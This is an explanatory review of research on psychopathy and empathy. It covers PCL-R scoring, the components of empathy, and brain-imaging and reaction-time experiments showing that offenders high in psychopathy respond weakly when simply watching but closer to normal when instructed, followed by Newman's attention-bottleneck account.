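# Why people with psychopathy can empathise when asked but seldom do so unasked

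## Psychopathy, empathy, and the gap between ability and propensity

Psychopathy is a personality pattern of callousness, shallow emotion, manipulation and antisocial conduct. A lack of emotional depth has been part of its description since the American psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley set out the modern concept in the 1940s. For decades, most theories held that people with psychopathy hurt others easily because they cannot feel what others feel. Brain-imaging experiments from 2013 onwards gave researchers reason to doubt this. In a Dutch study by Harma Meffert and colleagues, 18 offenders with psychopathy watched short clips of two hands touching lovingly, painfully, dismissively or neutrally, and their brains responded more weakly than those of a comparison group. When the offenders watched the clips again while trying to feel what one of the actors felt, the difference nearly vanished, according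 to Medical Xpress' *Brain research shows psychopathic criminals do not lack empathy* (2013).

So the same people seem to lack empathy when left to themselves but look close to normal when asked to empathise. Whether this means they have empathy depends on what a psychopathy score measures, which part of empathy is in question, and what the brain scans detected.

### Psychopathy as a matter of degree

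According to *A Bayesian Account of Psychopathy*, studies using clinicians' ratings and studies using questionnaires both find that psychopathic characteristics lie on a continuum with normal personality, so that people have more or less of them. Everyday speech, by contrast, treats "psychopaths" as a separate kind of person.

The standard measure of psychopathy is the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R, which the psychologist Robert Hare published in 1991. A trained rater interviews the person at length about school, work, family and crime, usually checks the answers against institutional files, and then scores 20 items. Each item gets 0 if the characteristic is absent, 1 if partly present and 2 if clearly present, for a total of 0 to 40. Raters commonly apply the label "psychopathy" to scores of 30 or more. This cutoff is a convention, and an offender who scores 29 differs very little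 from one who scores 31. *Psychopathic traits among a consecutive sample of Finnish pretrial fire-setting offenders* notes that Scandinavian researchers have often used 25 instead.

A typical offender scores well below the cutoff of 30 but well above zero. In *Capacity for upregulation of emotional processing in psychopathy*, Shane and Groat (2018) tested 67 people on probation or parole around Albuquerque, New Mexico. The mean score was about 22, and only 15 people reached 30.

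The items fall into two groups, and people who score high on one often, but not always, score high on the other. Factor 1 covers interpersonal and emotional traits: glib charm, grandiosity, lying, manipulation, lack of remorse, shallow emotion, lack of empathy and failure to accept responsibility. Factor 2 covers lifestyle and antisocial behaviour, such as impulsivity, living off others, poor self-control and early behavioural problems. *Psychopathic traits modulate brain responses to drug cues in incarcerated offenders* gives the ranges as 0 to 16 for Factor 1 and 0 to 20 for Factor 2; the remaining two items count only towards the total.

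The split matters because people can reach the cut-off of 30 with very different scores on Factor 1. Someone with full marks on Factor 2 and the two leftover items has 24 points, and needs only 6 of the 16 points on Factor 1. Another person could reach 30 with full marks on Factor 1 and a middling record of impulsive and criminal behaviour. Both would enter an experiment as "high psychopathy", though the emotional traits relevant to empathy are far more pronounced in the second.

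"Lack of empathy" is itself one of the 20 items, so the finding that high scorers show less empathy is partly a matter of definition. It is more informative to ask when they show less.

Estimates of how common psychopathy is depend heavily on the instrument used to measure it. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) pooled 15 studies covering 11,497 adults and found a prevalence of 4.5 per cent, but only 1.2 per cent when psychopathy was measured with the PCL-R. The rate is much higher among adult prisoners, at roughly 15 to 25 per cent according to an estimate cited in *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals* (Chang, Tillem and colleagues, 2021).

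### Offenders and students

The PCL-R requires a trained rater, a two-hour interview and access to records such as prison files, so many researchers instead give questionnaires to students or members of the public. Participants rate how much they agree with statements about topics such as manipulation, remorse and risk-taking. High scorers are best described as having psychopathic traits, since a high score is not a clinical rating. The thresholds can also be loose. Two of the student studies that Sanz-García and colleagues reviewed counted participants as psychopathic if they scored 3 or more on at least eight of sixteen questionnaire items.

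*Evaluating the validity of brief prototype‐based informant ratings of triarchic psychopathy traits* reports that critics object to self-report questionnaires because deceit and poor self-insight are part of psychopathy, and because offenders facing sentencing or parole have good reason to shade their answers. Chang and colleagues, however, judge the questionnaires valid in research settings, where less depends on the result, and find that the scores agree well with clinical ratings. Their own review still gives some grounds for caution about insight, because parents and teachers report that callous young people have problems understanding others, while the young people themselves report few or none.

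Students have lower psychopathy scores than offenders and vary less, so a study of students may underestimate or miss a real relationship between psychopathy and some response, a point made in *Adults with more severe psychopathy in the community show increased social discounting*. Finding no effect among undergraduates is therefore weak evidence that none exists among prisoners.

Offender samples cover a wide range of psychopathy scores, but high and low scorers also differ in other ways. In Shane and Groat's study, all 15 high scorers and 21 of the 23 low scorers had a history of substance use disorder, but the high scorers averaged about 27 years of regular drug use, summed across substances, compared with about 15 for the low scorers. This difference could partly explain a weak brain response in the high scorers, so Shane and Groat reran their analyses with drug use taken into account.

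### The parts of empathy

Psychologists use the word "empathy" for several processes, which Lockwood (2016) distinguishes in *The anatomy of empathy*. *Affective empathy* is feeling something like what another person feels, as a result of watching or imagining their experience, while knowing that the feeling came from the other person. This knowledge separates it from contagion, as when one baby cries because another does. *Cognitive empathy* is working out what another person thinks or feels. *Empathic concern*, also called sympathy or compassion, is caring about another person's welfare and wanting to relieve their suffering. *The Empathic Brain of Psychopaths* (van Dongen, 2020) describes affective empathy as feeling as the other person feels, and concern as feeling for them.

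Suppose a boy falls off his bicycle in front of his classmates and starts to cry. One passer-by winces, feels slightly sick, and hurries away so as not to see any more. She has affective empathy but not enough concern to stop. A paramedic with twenty years in the job feels no pang as he cleans the wound, but he wants the boy to be all right. He has concern but little affective empathy. An older classmate sees exactly how humiliated the boy is and picks the remark that will make it worse. He has excellent cognitive empathy but lacks both affective empathy and concern.

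The classmate is the one who resembles the usual picture of psychopathy, since manipulating people requires a fair idea of what they think and want. A finding about "empathy" therefore means little until one knows which part the researchers measured. The Interpersonal Reactivity Index, one of the most widely used empathy questionnaires, has scales for perspective taking, concern, personal distress and fantasy, but Lockwood points out that none of them specifically measures sharing another person's feeling. A low score on its concern scale shows that someone reports caring little, not that they feel nothing.

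Tasks also differ in whether participants are asked to empathise. Chang and colleagues divide tests of cognitive empathy into explicit and implicit ones. In an explicit test, participants see a photograph of a face and choose which of four words best describes the person's feeling. In an implicit test, they might watch a story in which somebody moves a ball while its owner is out of the room. Researchers track their eyes, and participants who look where the owner wrongly believes the ball to be have followed her thinking without being asked.

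### What a brain scanner measures

Most experiments on instructed empathy use functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI). The scanner tracks blood oxygen levels, which change a few seconds after a patch of brain tissue becomes more active, but it does not record thoughts or feelings. Because the whole brain is always somewhat active, the raw signal means little, so researchers use a *contrast*, which is the signal in one condition minus the signal in another that is as similar as possible.

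If a region's signal is 0.5 (in arbitrary units) while a participant watches a hand clip showing a painful touch and 0.2 while he watches one showing a neutral touch, the contrast is 0.3. If an offender group's contrast is only 0.1, the researchers will report reduced activity, but the cause could be a weaker response to the painful clip or a stronger response to the neutral one. The contrast also reflects any difference between the clips besides pain, such as faster movement in a slap.

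A *vicarious activation* is a response to someone else's experience in a brain region that also responds to one's own similar experience. Lockwood describes a study by Tania Singer and colleagues that became a model for later work. Participants in the scanner either received a painful stimulus or saw a cue showing that their partner, in the same room, was receiving one. Both cases activated the anterior insula, a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, and part of the anterior cingulate cortex, which lies along the midline. The somatosensory cortex, which registers touch and its location on the body, responded more to participants' own pain. People who described themselves as more concerned for others showed stronger responses to their partner's pain. To find which regions responded to first-hand experience, Meffert and colleagues also performed the touches and slaps from their hand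 clips on the participants in the scanner.

Researchers use vicarious activation as a stand-in for affective empathy, but it is an imperfect one. The result depends on the kind of stimulus. Lockwood cites a pooled analysis in which pictures of hands and feet in painful situations engaged the somatosensory cortex but abstract cues did not, which suggests that some of the response concerns seen movement and touch more than shared pain. Two experiences can also involve the same brain region without being alike. Normal vicarious activation is evidence that something relevant is happening, but it doesn't show how much the person feels or whether he cares.

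### Ability and propensity

A woman might grow up speaking Hungarian, then live in Chicago for thirty years without using it because her husband and friends don't speak it. A researcher who recorded everything she said for a month would hear no Hungarian, but if he asked her to telephone an aunt in Budapest, she would talk fluently for an hour.

The phone call shows *ability*, what a person can do when the conditions and prompting are favourable, and the month of recordings shows *propensity*, what she tends to do unprompted in ordinary conditions. Neither measurement can replace the other, because the researcher would wrongly conclude from the recordings alone that she knows no Hungarian, and he could not tell from the call alone how rarely she speaks it. Her husband would need the recordings to predict what he will hear at breakfast.

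Experiments on empathy in psychopathy can measure either propensity or ability. In a *passive condition*, participants watch pictures or clips as they normally would. In an *instructed condition*, the experimenter tells them to empathise, take the other person's perspective or increase their emotion. Shane and Groat observe that most earlier research on emotion in psychopathy used only passive conditions. Decades of such results show that people with high psychopathy scores do not respond normally, but not that they are unable to. Supporting a claim of inability requires finding that the deficit persists when they try.

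Christian Keysers and Valeria Gazzola, who worked on the Dutch study, introduced the terms ability and propensity to this debate, and Gazzola describes psychopathy as perhaps a "reduced propensity to empathize, paired with a preserved capacity". If the capacity is there, treatment has to make its use habitual rather than build it from nothing. A preserved capacity might also help explain how someone can read and charm a victim and then harm her without feeling distress, although Medical Xpress noted that nobody had established whether people with psychopathy switch their empathy on and off by themselves as a situation requires.

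### Three explanations

Researchers have offered three main accounts of why instruction makes such a difference. On the *attention view*, which draws on work by the psychologist Joseph Newman and colleagues, people with psychopathy miss others' distress when it lies outside the goal they are pursuing. An instruction to empathise makes the other person's feelings the goal, so they respond to them. On the *motivation view*, they can empathise, but whether they do depends on what it is worth to them, and an experimenter's request gives them a reason to make the effort. On the *affective-deficit view*, whose best-known version comes from James Blair's work on responses to others' distress, the emotional response itself is weak. Instruction lets them compensate, for example by deliberately imagining or reasoning out what the other person must feel, but does not remove the underlying weakness.

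## The experiments that compare spontaneous with instructed empathy

To find out whether a request changes how people with high psychopathy scores respond, researchers have to measure the same people with and without the request and keep everything else as similar as possible. Two early studies measured bodily reactions. According to Shane and Groat, participants with differing levels of psychopathic traits viewed emotional material, and the researchers told them either to watch it or to regulate their emotions by experiencing or suppressing them. Nentjes and colleagues found no physiological differences between high and low scorers. Casey and colleagues (2013) found only a vague relationship between the emotional traits of psychopathy and heart rate variability, the small variation in the time between heartbeats.

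These results settle little because Nentjes and colleagues found no gap when people simply watched, so an instruction had no gap to close. Four other experiments did find one, three using brain scans and one using reaction times.

### Feeling with someone on film

High-security institutions rarely have research scanners, and most justice systems will not pay to transport prisoners to one. The Dutch authorities paid, so Meffert and colleagues could scan 18 offenders with psychopathy and 26 control participants in Groningen. According to the Oxford media release on the study, the researchers first asked participants to watch the hand clips as they would watch one of their favourite films, then to watch them again while trying to feel what one of the people on screen felt. Participants experienced similar touches themselves only after both viewings.

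The researchers used that final part to decide where to look for vicarious activations, so they did not have to assume in advance that activity in the insula, for example, means the same thing in everyone.

During the first viewing, the offenders' responses were weaker than the controls' in regions involved in their own actions, sensations and emotions, such as the motor cortex, the somatosensory cortex and the insula. Their brains therefore responded less strongly to the movement and touch in the clips, as well as to the emotion.

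Valeria Gazzola told the press that, with the instruction to empathise, the group differences "almost entirely disappeared". The paper more cautiously describes the differences as markedly reduced, and its title calls the offenders' deliberate responses "relatively normal". A real difference may remain, and could easily be missed in groups of 18 and 26 people. With those numbers, an ordinary statistical test has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 0.9 standard deviations or more. A difference of 0.9 standard deviations would mean that the average offender responded less strongly than about four in five of the controls.

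The fixed order of the viewings also makes the results harder to interpret. The researchers could hardly have put the instructed viewing first, since people who have just spent ten minutes trying to feel what an actor feels may carry on doing so. But this meant that the instructed viewing was also a repeat. If the clips bored the controls the second time and their responses fell, the gap between the groups would narrow even if the offenders' responses did not rise. The controls may also have been empathising freely from the start, which would have left their responses less room to rise.

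Yandell's *Getting Psychopaths to Empathize* quotes Christian Keysers, the senior researcher, as saying of empathy that people with psychopathy "have a switch to turn it on and off" and that it seems to be off by default. The scans fit a milder description. The offenders' ordinary response was weaker than the controls' but not absent, and the experimenters, not the offenders, prompted the change.

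The pattern may not be specific to psychopathy. Gillespie and colleagues wrote to the journal summarising data on autism, and Keysers, Meffert and Gazzola (2014) discussed the comparison in *Reply*. The data suggest that autistic people's vicarious activations can be fairly normal when the instructions encourage them and abnormal when the instructions do not. Autistic people are not known for callousness or violence, so if they show the same gap between spontaneous and instructed responses, the gap cannot by itself explain why people with psychopathy harm others.

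### Raising concern for people in pain

Someone can share a stranger's pain without wanting to help him, so concern is worth testing separately. Arbuckle and Shane (2017) tested it in offenders by showing them pictures of people in pain. According to Shane and Groat, the offenders either looked at the pictures as they normally would or tried to increase or decrease their concern for the people in them.

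When they simply watched, high scorers responded more weakly in the insula, the anterior cingulate cortex and parts of the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain. When they tried to raise their concern, the gap shrank or closed. Shane and Groat use a single phrase, "significantly reduced or completely nullified", for the results of both this experiment and the Dutch one, so we can safely conclude only that the gap became clearly smaller in the later experiment.

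It is also uncertain what the offenders did in response to the instruction. An offender who saw a picture of fingers trapped in a car door might have felt sympathy, remembered trapping his own fingers, reasoned that the injury must hurt a great deal, or just looked at the hand more closely. Any of these could plausibly raise activity in regions that respond to pain, but only the first is concern. Shane and Groat raise a version of this objection to both experiments, suggesting that high scorers may have strengthened their intellectual grasp of the other person's pain without feeling much themselves.

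### Turning one's own emotions up and down

Shane and Groat tried to avoid the problem by asking participants about their own emotions. They recruited people through probation offices, halfway houses, drug courts and treatment centres. Of the 85 who agreed to take part, 67 provided usable data: 23 with PCL-R scores of 20 or below, 29 with scores from 21 to 29, and 15 with scores of 30 or more. The high group's scores reflected more than criminal history, since its mean on Factor 1, which covers the interpersonal and emotional traits, was 12.4 out of 16, compared with 4.5 in the low group.

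Each trial began with a cross on the screen for one second. The word "watch", "increase" or "decrease" then appeared for two seconds, followed by a picture for six seconds. Participants then had three seconds to rate the strength of their emotion from 1 to 4. There were 54 unpleasant pictures and 18 neutral ones, such as buildings and household items. On "increase" trials, participants tried to strengthen whatever emotion the picture naturally evoked. The researchers gave no advice on how to do this because they wanted to know whether high scorers could raise their emotional response by any means.

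The unpleasant pictures included burn victims and people crying, but also snakes, spiders and dead bodies. Recoiling from a spider does not involve empathy, so the experiment tested emotional response in general, including empathy. The results do not show how much of the effect came from the pictures of suffering people.

The design was better than the Dutch one in one respect: the instruction changed from trial to trial, so it did not depend on whether the participant had seen the material before. The researchers also made three sets of unpleasant pictures with matching content, each including a snake, a spider and a burn victim, and rotated which set went with which instruction across participants. A difference between "watch" and "increase" trials therefore can't come from one set being more unpleasant than another.

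On "watch" trials, the low and middle groups responded to unpleasant pictures in many brain regions, including the amygdala, a small, deep structure that many researchers expected to be underactive in psychopathy. The high group showed only small areas of activity, in the right amygdala and the visual cortex at the back of the brain. In the direct comparison, the high group's response was weaker in parts of the prefrontal cortex and in two regions further back, but not in the amygdala.

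On "increase" trials, activity rose in all three groups, and Shane and Groat found no region where it rose less in the high group. The groups could still have ended up at different levels. For example, if low scorers went from 0.5 to 0.7 and high scorers from 0.2 to 0.4 (invented numbers), both would have risen by 0.2, but the gap between them would still be 0.3.

The left insula provides better evidence, because there Shane and Groat compared the groups' response levels under each instruction. The high group's level was lower on "watch" trials but not detectably lower on "increase" trials. Across all 67 participants, higher PCL-R scores went with weaker left insula responses on "watch" trials, even after allowing for drug use, substance dependence and IQ, but not on "increase" trials. A formal test also confirmed that the effect of the instruction differed between the groups. This matters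 because a gap that is significant in one condition and not in another may not have changed much.

This result also has limits. Shane and Groat chose five regions in advance (the insula and amygdala on each side, and one area of the prefrontal cortex), and they report that the groups responded differently to the instruction only in the left insula. They give significance tests but not the size of the gap between the groups in either condition. With 15 high scorers and 52 others, they faced much the same problem as the Dutch team and could have missed a moderate remaining gap.

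They also compared the high scorers' response when trying with the other groups' response when only watching, and found no difference in any region, even with a lenient threshold. This is a fair measure of how strongly the high scorers could respond. It also means that they needed deliberate effort to reach the level the others reached just by watching.

The ratings and the brain activity did not always move together, as the averages across all participants show.

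| Trial | Mean emotion rating (1 to 4) | Brain activity |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral picture, "watch" | 1.49 | Lowest |
| Unpleasant picture, "watch" | 2.39 | Higher than for neutral pictures |
| Unpleasant picture, "increase" | 2.77 | Higher than on "watch" trials across much of the brain |
| Unpleasant picture, "decrease" | 2.10 | Also higher than on "watch" trials in several regions |

Trying to feel more raised the average rating by 0.38 points. This was a smaller effect than that of the pictures' unpleasantness, as people who only watched rated unpleasant pictures 0.90 points above neutral ones. The three groups' ratings did not differ significantly on any kind of trial, so high scorers reported feeling about as much as everyone else while they simply watched, even though their brains responded less.

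One possible reason is that a four-point scale is too crude to pick up the difference. Another is that high scorers reported what they thought people normally feel, which would fit with concerns about self-report in psychopathy. The weaker brain signal may also exaggerate how little they felt. Shane and Groat favour taking the ratings seriously, because from one picture to the next they tracked brain activity at least as closely in high scorers as in the others. That is some evidence that the ratings were honest, but someone could accurately rank which pictures moved them more while feeling little about any of them.

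Participants said they felt less on the "decrease" trials, yet no region became less active, and activity rose in the insula on both sides, the cingulate cortex and elsewhere. This suggests that the scans partly reflected the effort of following an instruction. If so, some of the rise on "increase" trials might reflect effort too.

To separate emotion from effort, Shane and Groat compared "increase" with "decrease" trials directly, since both take effort but only "increase" trials should produce more emotion. Across the whole sample, activity was higher on "increase" trials in the left insula, the amygdala and several other regions. When they analysed each group separately, only the middle and high groups showed this pattern. In the low group, activity was higher on "increase" trials only in the visual cortex, and it was lower in several frontal and parietal regions. Shane and Groat suggest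 that people with higher psychopathy scores may have a wider range between their strongest and weakest responses. But one would expect people with ordinary emotional reactions to show the clearest difference between turning emotion up and turning it down. The low group didn't show this, so the comparison may not separate emotion from effort very well.

Shane and Groat scored the PCL-R from interviews alone, without checking prison or court files, and had no data on how closely two raters would agree. Because the checklist measures traits such as lying and manipulation, a participant's own account is an unreliable basis for scoring it. They point to earlier research that obtained useful results from interviews alone, and they call their own findings preliminary until someone replicates them with a larger sample.

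### Seeing what another person sees

All three scanning experiments concern emotional empathy. Drayton, Santos and Baskin-Sommers (2018), in *Psychopaths fail to automatically take the perspective of others*, looked for the same gap in a simple form of cognitive empathy. They gave 106 imprisoned men the dot perspective task, which uses reaction times to measure whether people register another person's point of view without meaning to.

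In this task a computer-drawn figure, the avatar, stands in a room with dots on its walls. If the avatar faces the right-hand wall, which has one dot, and another dot is on the wall behind it, the participant sees two dots and the avatar "sees" one. On some trials the participant has to verify how many dots the avatar sees, and on others how many he sees himself.

If the question is about the avatar, the right answer is one. People usually get it right, but they take longer than when both dots are in front of the avatar, because their own count of two interferes. Psychologists call this *egocentric interference*. If the question is about the participant's own view, the right answer is two and the avatar is irrelevant. People are still slower when the avatar's count differs from theirs, which is called *altercentric interference*. In an invented example, a man might take 600 milliseconds to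 confirm his own count when the avatar's count matches it and 640 when it does not. The extra 40 milliseconds suggests that he worked out what the avatar could see although nobody asked him to.

The prisoners with high psychopathy scores showed the usual egocentric interference and could answer questions about the avatar's view, but they lacked the usual altercentric interference. The higher a man's psychopathy score, the less the avatar's view affected him, according to the Atlantic article *How Psychopaths See the World* (2018). Drayton and colleagues also found that men with less altercentric interference had more assault charges. That link is weaker evidence than it may appear, because a history of crime and aggression also raises a person's PCL-R score.

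In most tests, a participant who is bored, careless or slow does worse, which is hard to tell from a real deficit. In this task, unlike the scanning experiments, the unusual result is a better performance, because a man who ignores the avatar answers questions about his own view faster. He is also unlikely to guess what the researchers are looking for, so he has little chance to present himself as more considerate than he is.

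The main dispute is over whether the task measures perspective-taking at all. Jones explains the problem in *Spontaneous Perspective-Taking and Psychopathic Traits*, a student project at the University of Pennsylvania. In 2014 Santiesteban and colleagues replaced the avatar with an arrow and found similar effects. An arrow has no point of view, so perhaps the avatar only directs people's eyes to one wall, making the dots there easier to count.

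Jones argues that the experiments behind this dispute have weaknesses. They used small samples of undergraduates, and the same participants did both the avatar and the arrow versions, so doing one could have influenced how they approached the other. If the arrow explanation is right, though, the prison result would mean that men with high psychopathy scores are less distracted by an irrelevant pointer, a difference in attention that might have nothing to do with other people.

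Even if the task measures perspective-taking, it measures a very basic kind, since the avatar is not in pain and wants nothing. Jones says the task does not predict a person's ability to empathise.

Other research also supports the finding that high scorers do well when asked directly. Chang and colleagues reviewed the evidence and found that neither adults with psychopathy nor callous young people had trouble working out what others believe. One of them, Arielle Baskin-Sommers, also worked on the dot experiment, so the two sources are not fully independent, but the review covers many experiments by other teams.

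Results are mixed when the task is to work out what others feel. Chang and colleagues think this is because the tasks differ in difficulty. In one experiment, adolescents with strong callous traits watched a 15-minute film of a dinner party and were worse than others at judging what the characters felt. In another, adults with psychopathy could tell from a cartoon that one character loved an object, but struggled to judge whether he loved the same object as another character. So people high in these traits do well when the question is simple, but a direct request may not be enough when the scene is long or the judgment has several layers.

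### Replications and conflicting results

None of the four experiments exactly repeats another. The three scanning experiments used clips of hands, people in pain and a mixture of unpleasant pictures, and the participants tried to feel with someone, to care about someone, or to strengthen their own emotion. Because the results agree despite these differences, they are unlikely to come from a quirk of the hand clips. But Matthew Shane worked on two of the three, so the scanning evidence comes from only two research groups.

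The dot experiment has less supporting evidence. When Jones reviewed the literature, only Drayton and colleagues had used the task to study psychopathy. *Visual perspective taking neural processing in forensic cases with high density EEG* describes offenders who did the same task while researchers recorded their brain waves, but these offenders had been diagnosed with borderline personality disorder, so the study is not a replication.

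Many more researchers have scanned people with psychopathy while they merely watched or listened, and their results conflict, though some agree with the Dutch team's. *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism* reports brain scans of 19 offenders with high psychopathic traits, 20 autistic men and 19 controls, taken while they saw happy, angry and disgusted faces or heard laughter and crying. The offenders' responses were weaker in the regions for movement and touch for almost every expression. The autistic men's responses were also weaker, but less so and only for some emotions.

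Other studies found stronger responses, particularly in the insula. Healio's *Psychopaths' brain activity indicated less concern for others' well-being* (2013) covers an experiment in which Jean Decety and colleagues showed 80 prisoners scenes of people in pain. The 27 with high psychopathy scores responded less than the others in the prefrontal cortex but more in the insula. Shane and Groat list this experiment among those that found reduced responses, though the reduction was in the prefrontal cortex and not the insula. Nummenmaa's *Psychopathy in Criminal Offenders and General Population* (2021) reported that psychopathic offenders responded more strongly to violence than others did in the insula, the orbitofrontal cortex (just above the eyes), the cingulate cortex and the thalamus.

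The material may explain part of the conflict. A violent scene might excite a man with a history of violence, and the insula responds to many kinds of arousal, so a strong insula response is poor evidence that he shares the victim's pain. By the same reasoning, a weak insula response is poor evidence that he doesn't, and Shane and Groat found their clearest result in the left insula. This objection applies less to the Dutch experiment, because it examined regions that responded to the participants' own experience of touch and found weaker responses in several of them.

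One result conflicts with the finding that people with psychopathy can empathise when asked. In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy*, Decety, Chen and colleagues (2013) asked 121 prisoners to imagine either themselves or someone else in pain. Those who scored high on psychopathy still responded atypically to the other person's pain. The sample was larger than that of any of the three scanning experiments in which the gap shrank.

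### What an explanation has to cover

In several experiments, offenders with high PCL-R scores respond more weakly than low scorers or controls when they simply watch other people's touch or pain, or view unpleasant pictures. When an experimenter asks them to feel with the person, to care more or to strengthen their own emotion, their brain responses rise and the gap becomes much smaller, sometimes too small to detect in samples of 15 to 18 high scorers. On the dot task, another person's viewpoint affects their answers less than usual when it is irrelevant, although they can report it when asked. These findings support a narrower claim than "psychopaths can empathise when they want to".

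An explanation also has to account for results that don't fit a simple pattern. The weak spontaneous response appears when the stimuli include snakes and spiders, so a lack of interest in other people cannot be the whole cause. The dot task involves no emotion, so if its result holds up, weak emotion cannot be the whole cause either. High scorers sometimes show a stronger insula response than others without any instruction, and in at least one large sample, an instruction to imagine another person's pain did not produce a normal response. Researchers made the request in all of these experiments, so none of them shows how often people with psychopathy make the same effort on their own.

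## The attention view: others' distress is missed when it is not part of the goal

Joseph Newman, Arielle Baskin-Sommers and colleagues developed an experiment for prisoners in which a coloured box and a letter, such as N, appear on a screen. A red box means that an electric shock may follow, but the prisoner's task is to report whether the letter is a capital. Most people would watch the box anyway. In a public lecture, *Inside the Criminal Mind*, Baskin-Sommers said that people with psychopathy "basically ignore the red box and just focus on the N". When their task is to watch the box, they do so just as easily.

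On the attention view, other people's suffering is usually like the red box, something outside the task at hand.

### From response modulation to a bottleneck

Newman's early experiments were about learning. In a *passive avoidance* task, players work out by trial and error when to hold back. For example, pressing a button might win ten cents when some numbers appear and lose ten cents when others do. *The interplay of attention and emotion* (Larson, Baskin-Sommers and colleagues, 2013) summarises studies of this kind by Newman and others from 1986 onwards. When their main aim was to win something, offenders with psychopathy were poor at holding back and sweated less at signs of punishment. When avoiding punishment became the main aim, these differences disappeared. So they could learn from punishment, but did so badly while pursuing a reward.

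Newman and colleagues explained this with the *response modulation hypothesis*. A driver hurrying to the airport usually notices a child near the kerb and slows down, although the child has nothing to do with his flight. He briefly shifts his attention away from his goal and adjusts his behaviour to what he sees. According to the hypothesis, people with psychopathy have trouble making this shift, so they carry on as before.

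The hypothesis applies to more than emotion. Baskin-Sommers gives the example of naming the colour of a blue box that has the word "red" in it. Most people hesitate because the word interferes, but people with psychopathy hesitate much less and so do better at the task.

By 2011, Newman and Baskin-Sommers had a more exact account of where the shift fails. They borrowed from attention research the idea of a *bottleneck*, a point early in perception where people process information one item at a time. In their model, once someone with psychopathy has focused on something relevant to his goal, the bottleneck blocks whatever else arrives. This makes him hard to distract, but he also misses warnings. Unlike the older hypothesis, the model makes the testable prediction that the order in which things appear should matter.

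### The shock experiments

A sudden loud noise makes people blink, and they blink harder if they are already afraid. Researchers call the increase *fear-potentiated startle*. It is useful in psychopathy research because the reflex is hard to fake.

Newman, Curtin and colleagues (2010), in *Attention moderates the fearlessness of psychopathic offenders*, measured startle in 125 prisoners to test the low-fear account. This account goes back to David Lykken's work in the 1950s and holds that people with psychopathy have a weak fear system. If so, their startle should be weak wherever they direct their attention. But the prisoners with psychopathy had a normal startle when the task focused them on the threat, and a weak one only when it focused them on something else. The result was essentially the same when the researchers used Factor 1 scores instead of total scores. Factor 1 includes the emotional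 traits, so a real lack of fear should have been easiest to see there.

Baskin-Sommers, Curtin and Newman (2011), in *Specifying the Attentional Selection That Moderates the Fearlessness of Psychopathic Offenders*, then varied whether the box or the letter appeared first, in a new sample of 87 prisoners. Larson and colleagues, who later used the same task in a scanner, describe it in detail. The box or the letter appears alone for a fifth of a second, and the other then joins it for another fifth. The screen goes blank for 1.2 seconds. A word then appears, and the prisoner presses a button to indicate whether it matches what he was attending to: "red" or "green" for the box, "upper" or "lower" for the letter. On one in five red-box trials, he receives a shock at the end of the blank period, at the strongest level he had said he could tolerate.

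The prisoner attends to the box in two conditions and to the letter in the other two. Within each pair, the thing he attends to appears first in one condition and second in the other.

In the 2011 experiment, prisoners with psychopathy had a weak startle in only one of the four conditions, when they were attending to the letter and it appeared first. When they were attending to the box, they startled normally even if the letter came first. So their startle was weak only when they had a different goal and a head start on it, though a fifth of a second was enough.

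One result doesn't fit the bottleneck model as well. When the box appeared first but prisoners were attending to the letter, those with both high psychopathy and a large working memory (the ability to hold information in mind while using it) also startled less. A bottleneck that closes after the first relevant item could not have kept out a box that was already on the screen. Baskin-Sommers, Curtin and Newman suggest that these men kept the letter task so firmly in mind that it reduced their fear, which is a different process from early selection.

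### What happened in the amygdala

Larson and colleagues tested whether the amygdala follows the same pattern. Earlier studies disagreed about whether it is underactive in psychopathy, possibly because their participants were attending to different things. The researchers used a mobile scanner at a medium-security prison in Wisconsin and obtained usable data from 24 men with psychopathy, whose PCL-R scores averaged about 31, and 25 other prisoners, whose scores averaged about 13.

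The result matched the prediction from the startle experiment. The men with psychopathy had a weaker right amygdala response to threat than the others only when the letter appeared first and they were attending to it. The average signals behind this result fit the prediction less neatly. The table gives the difference between red-box and green-box trials in each condition, calculated from the averages Larson and colleagues report.

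| Attending to | Appears first | Red minus green, men with psychopathy | Red minus green, other prisoners |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter | Letter | −0.098 | −0.001 |
| Letter | Box | +0.030 | −0.026 |
| Box | Box | +0.019 | −0.118 |
| Box | Letter | −0.006 | +0.003 |

If the amygdala responded to threat, the numbers for the other prisoners should be clearly positive, but none is. In the condition that produced the group difference, the other prisoners' amygdala signal was nearly the same for red and green boxes, while the signal in the men with psychopathy fell when the box was red. When the task was to watch the box and the box came first, the other prisoners' signal also fell significantly on red-box trials. This experiment's finding that men with psychopathy respond normally when they attend to a threat therefore depends on comparing them with a group that showed no ordinary threat response.

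Larson and colleagues acknowledge they did not expect this. They point out that a meta-analysis found no consistent amygdala response in healthy people who had been told which cue predicts a shock, and that demanding tasks are known to dampen amygdala activity. They also argue that the relative levels still matter, because the startle experiment used the same task and found nearly the same group differences. The last argument is good, but it means the startle results support the scans more than the reverse.

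The scans did suggest a possible mechanism. In the condition that produced the group difference, men with psychopathy had more activity than the other prisoners in the left lateral prefrontal cortex, a region that helps people select what matters for a task. The more active this region was, the weaker their amygdala response, with correlations between −0.44 and −0.73 in three areas. This relationship was not significant in the other prisoners. Prefrontal activity statistically accounted for the whole group difference in amygdala response.

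Larson and colleagues attribute this to the bottleneck, with intense concentration on the letter shutting out the threat. But the causation could also run the other way, since a man who isn't much bothered by the prospect of a shock will find it easier to concentrate on a letter. Both signals came from the same moments in the same 49 men, so the correlation cannot show which caused the other.

Newman, Curtin and Baskin-Sommers worked on all three experiments. The laboratory's own summary, the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Fearlessness in Psychopathy*, describes the result as "convincingly demonstrated". The startle pattern did appear in two separate samples, and the team predicted the 2013 result, but "convincingly" seems premature until another group obtains the same result.

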